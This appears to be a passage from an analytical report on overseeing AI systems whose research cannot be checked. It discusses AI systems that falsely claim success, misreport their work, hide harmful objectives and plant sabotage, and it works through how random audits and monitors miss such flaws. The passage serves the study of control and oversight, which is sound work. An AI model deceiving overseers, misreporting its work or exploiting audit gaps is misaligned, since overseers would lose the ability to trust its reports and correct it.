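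The rule places the burden of proof on whoever produced the work. Otherwise an overseer who finds nothing wrong with a report may feel bound to accept it, and overseers usually find nothing wrong with work they cannot check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same principle to companies, which should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case is one way to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries were using safety cases long before AI companies took an interest.

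A laboratory could require less evidence to act on an AI system's warning than on its reassurance. An uncertified warning could justify delaying a release for a week, even though an uncertified reassurance could not justify going ahead, because a mistaken reassurance could do far more harm than a week's delay. A saboteur could exploit this policy to slow the laboratory down by raising one false warning after another, so the laboratory would need to limit how long a warning counts without further evidence.

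Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case relies on debate, use a more precise restriction. They require a *low-stakes* setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The most harm that any one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before the company can retrain it, must be small compared with everything at stake. If the worst decision wastes a $5,000 experiment and the system makes 40 decisions before retraining, the company could lose up to $200,000. Frequent retraining would not help if one decision could release a dangerous model.

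With a perfect training signal, the limit on the total loss compared with a fully aligned system would grow no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions would at most double it. On uncertified work the signal is far from perfect, so the company can't count on this limit. Buhl and colleagues also describe a copy of the agent that advises staff but can't run code. It can influence the world only by persuading people, which is also how a flawed report causes harm.

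A strict rule against relying on uncertified judgement would be hard to follow, because every argument for releasing an advanced system will include some. The laboratory can at least name the judgements that a decision depends on and have people make them, with the AI system's opinion as one input. But the system may still influence the decision more than it appears to if it also chose which evidence those people saw.

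### Credit for admitting failure

Changing the rewards used in training might reduce the number of misleading reports. Suppose a system has failed at a task. Claiming success earns 1 point if the grader believes the claim and nothing otherwise, and admitting failure earns nothing. If the grader believes 40 per cent of false claims, lying earns 0.4 points on average. The laboratory could give 0.5 points for admitting failure, but then a system could earn half the reward for success on every task without attempting any of them.

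A penalty avoids that problem. If the system loses 1 point when the grader catches a false claim, lying is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, and admitting failure is the better choice even if it earns nothing. But on work that is hard to check, the grader might believe 80 per cent of false claims. Lying is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, and the penalty would have to exceed 4 points to make it unprofitable. A grader that weak would also mistake some honest reports for false ones and penalise them just as heavily.

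In OpenAI's 2025 work on *confessions*, the model answers and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. A model that cheated keeps whatever the cheating earned and gains more by admitting it, so it has little reason to hide what it did. For the same reason, the confession reward alone does nothing to discourage cheating. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour.

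Confession training changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* warns that this could in theory make the model worse at its tasks, or force developers to trade ability against honesty. The paper proposes putting an honest "personality" in a small add-on that stays off while the model does its main work, so that training the add-on can't change how the model does that work.

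Training models to admit even trivial mistakes may make them more likely to admit hidden harmful objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to make occasional factual errors on simple questions and admit them when asked. The researchers then gave the models an ordinary task along with a hidden harmful one, told them not to get caught, and questioned them. They scored the questioning with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of accusations that were correct. Out of a maximum of 1, the trained models scored 0.98 and revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, while untrained models lied and scored 0.

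These results are encouraging because the training never involved hidden objectives. But the objectives came from the researchers' instructions, and an objective that a model acquired during training might be harder to uncover. A model also can't confess an error it hasn't detected. Rewarding honest confessions requires knowing which ones are honest, so the laboratory must train on tasks it can check and hope that the habit carries over to tasks it can't. In the meantime, asking a model whether it took shortcuts takes very little effort, and Greenblatt's models usually admitted theirs when he asked.

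### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Training can make even sound work hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

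Kirchner and colleagues then tried a *prover-verifier game*, in which a large model writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. As a "helpful" prover, the large model is rewarded most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover, for wrong solutions that convince it. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from both roles, including wrong ones that earlier verifiers accepted. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that convinced the verifier.

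As hoped, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, ending about where they had been before training made the solutions hard to read. The results depended on the relative size of the two models. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions stayed hard to read. The sneaky solutions also became subtler, and people seemed to get worse at judging them, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

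Making the model's work more readable lowered its accuracy, a loss the researchers called a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the 2024 model's accuracy at 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct.

Whether the clearer model's answers justify the loss of accuracy depends on how well the overseer can use them. Suppose the overseer can't judge the more accurate model's answers at all and accepts all 100, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose also that the clearer model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and that a check accepts 57 of those and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. Wrong answers then fall from 20 per cent of those accepted to under 7 per cent. With the clearer model, the overseer accepts 23 fewer correct answers and 16 fewer wrong ones, so that model is the better choice if a wrong answer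 does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss of accuracy in their experiment by training one model only to solve problems and another, the *translator*, to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier while keeping the final answer. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. A single model trained much as in 2024 got 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee suggest that it may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Their models were small and old, and they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

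The translator loses reward when it makes a solver's wrong answer convincing. If the training works, good solutions usually pass the check after translation and bad ones do not. This raises the checker's completeness, the share of good solutions it accepts, so a missing certificate becomes stronger evidence of a flaw.

But the translator only has to preserve the answer, so it may replace the solver's argument with a different one, as GPT-6 Astra did when it turned a bad proof into valid Lean code. This is acceptable if the overseer needs only the answer, but it reveals less about whether the solver reasons soundly and can therefore be trusted with the next problem. An argument can also look clear and still be hard to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step may follow smoothly from the last while the text skips reasoning that only a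 strong model could supply.

Both experiments relied on mathematics problems with known answers. If research rests on concepts that people lack, a weaker checker may not be able to follow any version of it.

### Random audits

A laboratory that can't examine everything closely can audit a random sample. Suppose it audits 10 per cent of a system's work, and an audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw that auditing can detect. A piece with such a flaw then has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one of n such pieces is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

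| Flawed pieces | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 90 | 99% |

Audits like these will probably expose a system that repeatedly plants flaws, but not quickly. On average, 19 flawed pieces get through before the first is caught. Of 45 flawed pieces, the audits find only two or three. A catch is valuable mainly because it gives the laboratory reason to stop relying on the system and recheck its earlier work.

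If one flaw is enough to do the damage, random audits hardly help, since the saboteur succeeds 95 times in 100. The laboratory can do better by auditing all the work that matters most. Suppose it can carry out 100 audits for 1,000 pieces of work, of which 20 feed directly into a decision to release a model. Auditing all 20 raises the chance of catching a flaw in any one of them from 5 to 50 per cent. The remaining 80 audits cover about 8 per cent of the other work, where there would have to be 56 flawed pieces, instead of 45, for a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. This seems worthwhile, provided the laboratory knows in advance which 20 pieces matter, though the audits would still miss half of the flaws in those pieces.

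The table is also too optimistic if auditors always miss the same kinds of flaw. Suppose they always recognise half of all kinds and never recognise the rest, and a system plants the same kind 45 times. The chance of catching the system falls from 90 to about 50 per cent, and would barely rise if it planted more flaws of that kind.

Penalties can deter cheating even when audits are rare, provided the people audited have something to lose. If a false tax return has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, a fine of more than 19 times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average. It is much less clear what a scheming AI system would have to lose. The laboratory can retrain it or shut it down, but a system that expects a newer model to replace it within months may think it has little to lose. A system that cares about some outcome in the world, and not about its own survival, may be willing to be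 caught if that helps bring the outcome about.

Penalties could also make honest systems worse, because training that punishes the flaws auditors find will favour the ones they miss.

### False alarms

Auditors looking for sabotage will also suspect honest work. Suppose a system sabotages 1 per cent of 10,000 pieces of work, and an audit of every piece flags half of the sabotaged work and 30 per cent of the honest work. The audit would flag 50 sabotaged pieces and 2,970 honest ones.

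| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 50 | 50 |
| Honest | 2,970 | 6,930 |

Only 50 of the 3,020 flags (1.7 per cent) are correct. An unflagged piece still has a 0.7 per cent chance of having been sabotaged, compared with 1 per cent before the audit. The audit took a great deal of labour and hardly changed what the laboratory should believe about any particular piece.

Further audits would help only slowly. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by 50/30, so it would take nine flags on the same piece to make sabotage as likely as not. Reducing false alarms would help more. If the audit flagged only 0.5 per cent of honest work, about half of its flags would be correct.

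Real audits can be about this weak or weaker. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors mostly failed to tell sabotaged projects from honest ones.

An overseer should therefore treat a flag as a reason to repeat or repair the work, not as proof of sabotage. Many flagged pieces will contain an honest error worth fixing. But if the laboratory punished the system for every flag, more than 98 per cent of the punishments would be for work that nobody had sabotaged.

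Other safeguards are designed for an AI system that may be hostile. The laboratory generally limits what the system can reach or change, keeps records the system can't alter, has someone else watch what it does, and gives it only work whose failure the laboratory could survive. The great advantage of these safeguards is that the laboratory doesn't need to know whether the system is scheming. They are better at stopping harmful actions, such as breaking out of a test environment, than at revealing an error in a finished report that looks sound.

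### What developers committed to in 2026

In August, OpenAI applied a version of the burden-of-proof rule to itself. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for that stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures including reviewing training data by hand, penalising models that exploit their tests, keeping records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm. OpenAI would like the documentation for each run to become a full safety case, but calls this "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI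 can easily match those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The guidelines also cover how the company decides, requiring people to record their objections in advance and senior leaders to approve. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The blogger also wanted attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when somebody prevents it. That would matter for sabotage, because a planted flaw is equally strong evidence about the system whether or not an audit catches it.

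In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. A company can therefore hold back a product because of false reports. But OpenAI could do so because its tests showed that the reports were false, and no test can show this for uncertified research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before its public release. These measures cover more than the September guidelines, which applied only to reinforcement learning, and more than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers internal models only in some cases. However, the post says only that OpenAI's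 safety advisory group "may" review the decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, and both bodies belong to OpenAI.

Anthropic has promised to check whether a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses to train its main models fits its published principles for Claude. It will look for glaring inconsistencies of a kind that Claude can detect, and describe the process in its risk reports. This could catch a reward that openly favours overclaiming, but not a subtle bias that Claude shares. Anthropic says it will work on extending the review later to models for high-stakes internal use.

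Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed wider rules on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they include risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent evaluators with employee-like access, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and plans to try a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks is long enough to run many tests with known answers, but probably too short to repeat a large research project.

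Some critics think that slowing down is not enough, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control, and the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to act. The government would therefore bear much of the burden of proof, and finding that a model's safety research was unreliable would not be enough by itself to block the model.

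OpenAI's proposal of about the same date would require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. As described, neither this proposal nor the other commitments limit how much of a safety case may rest on research that an AI system did and nobody could check, so a company could follow all the procedures and still base its decision on such work.

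Deciding when a model has reached the next level poses a similar problem. OpenAI wants to rely mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
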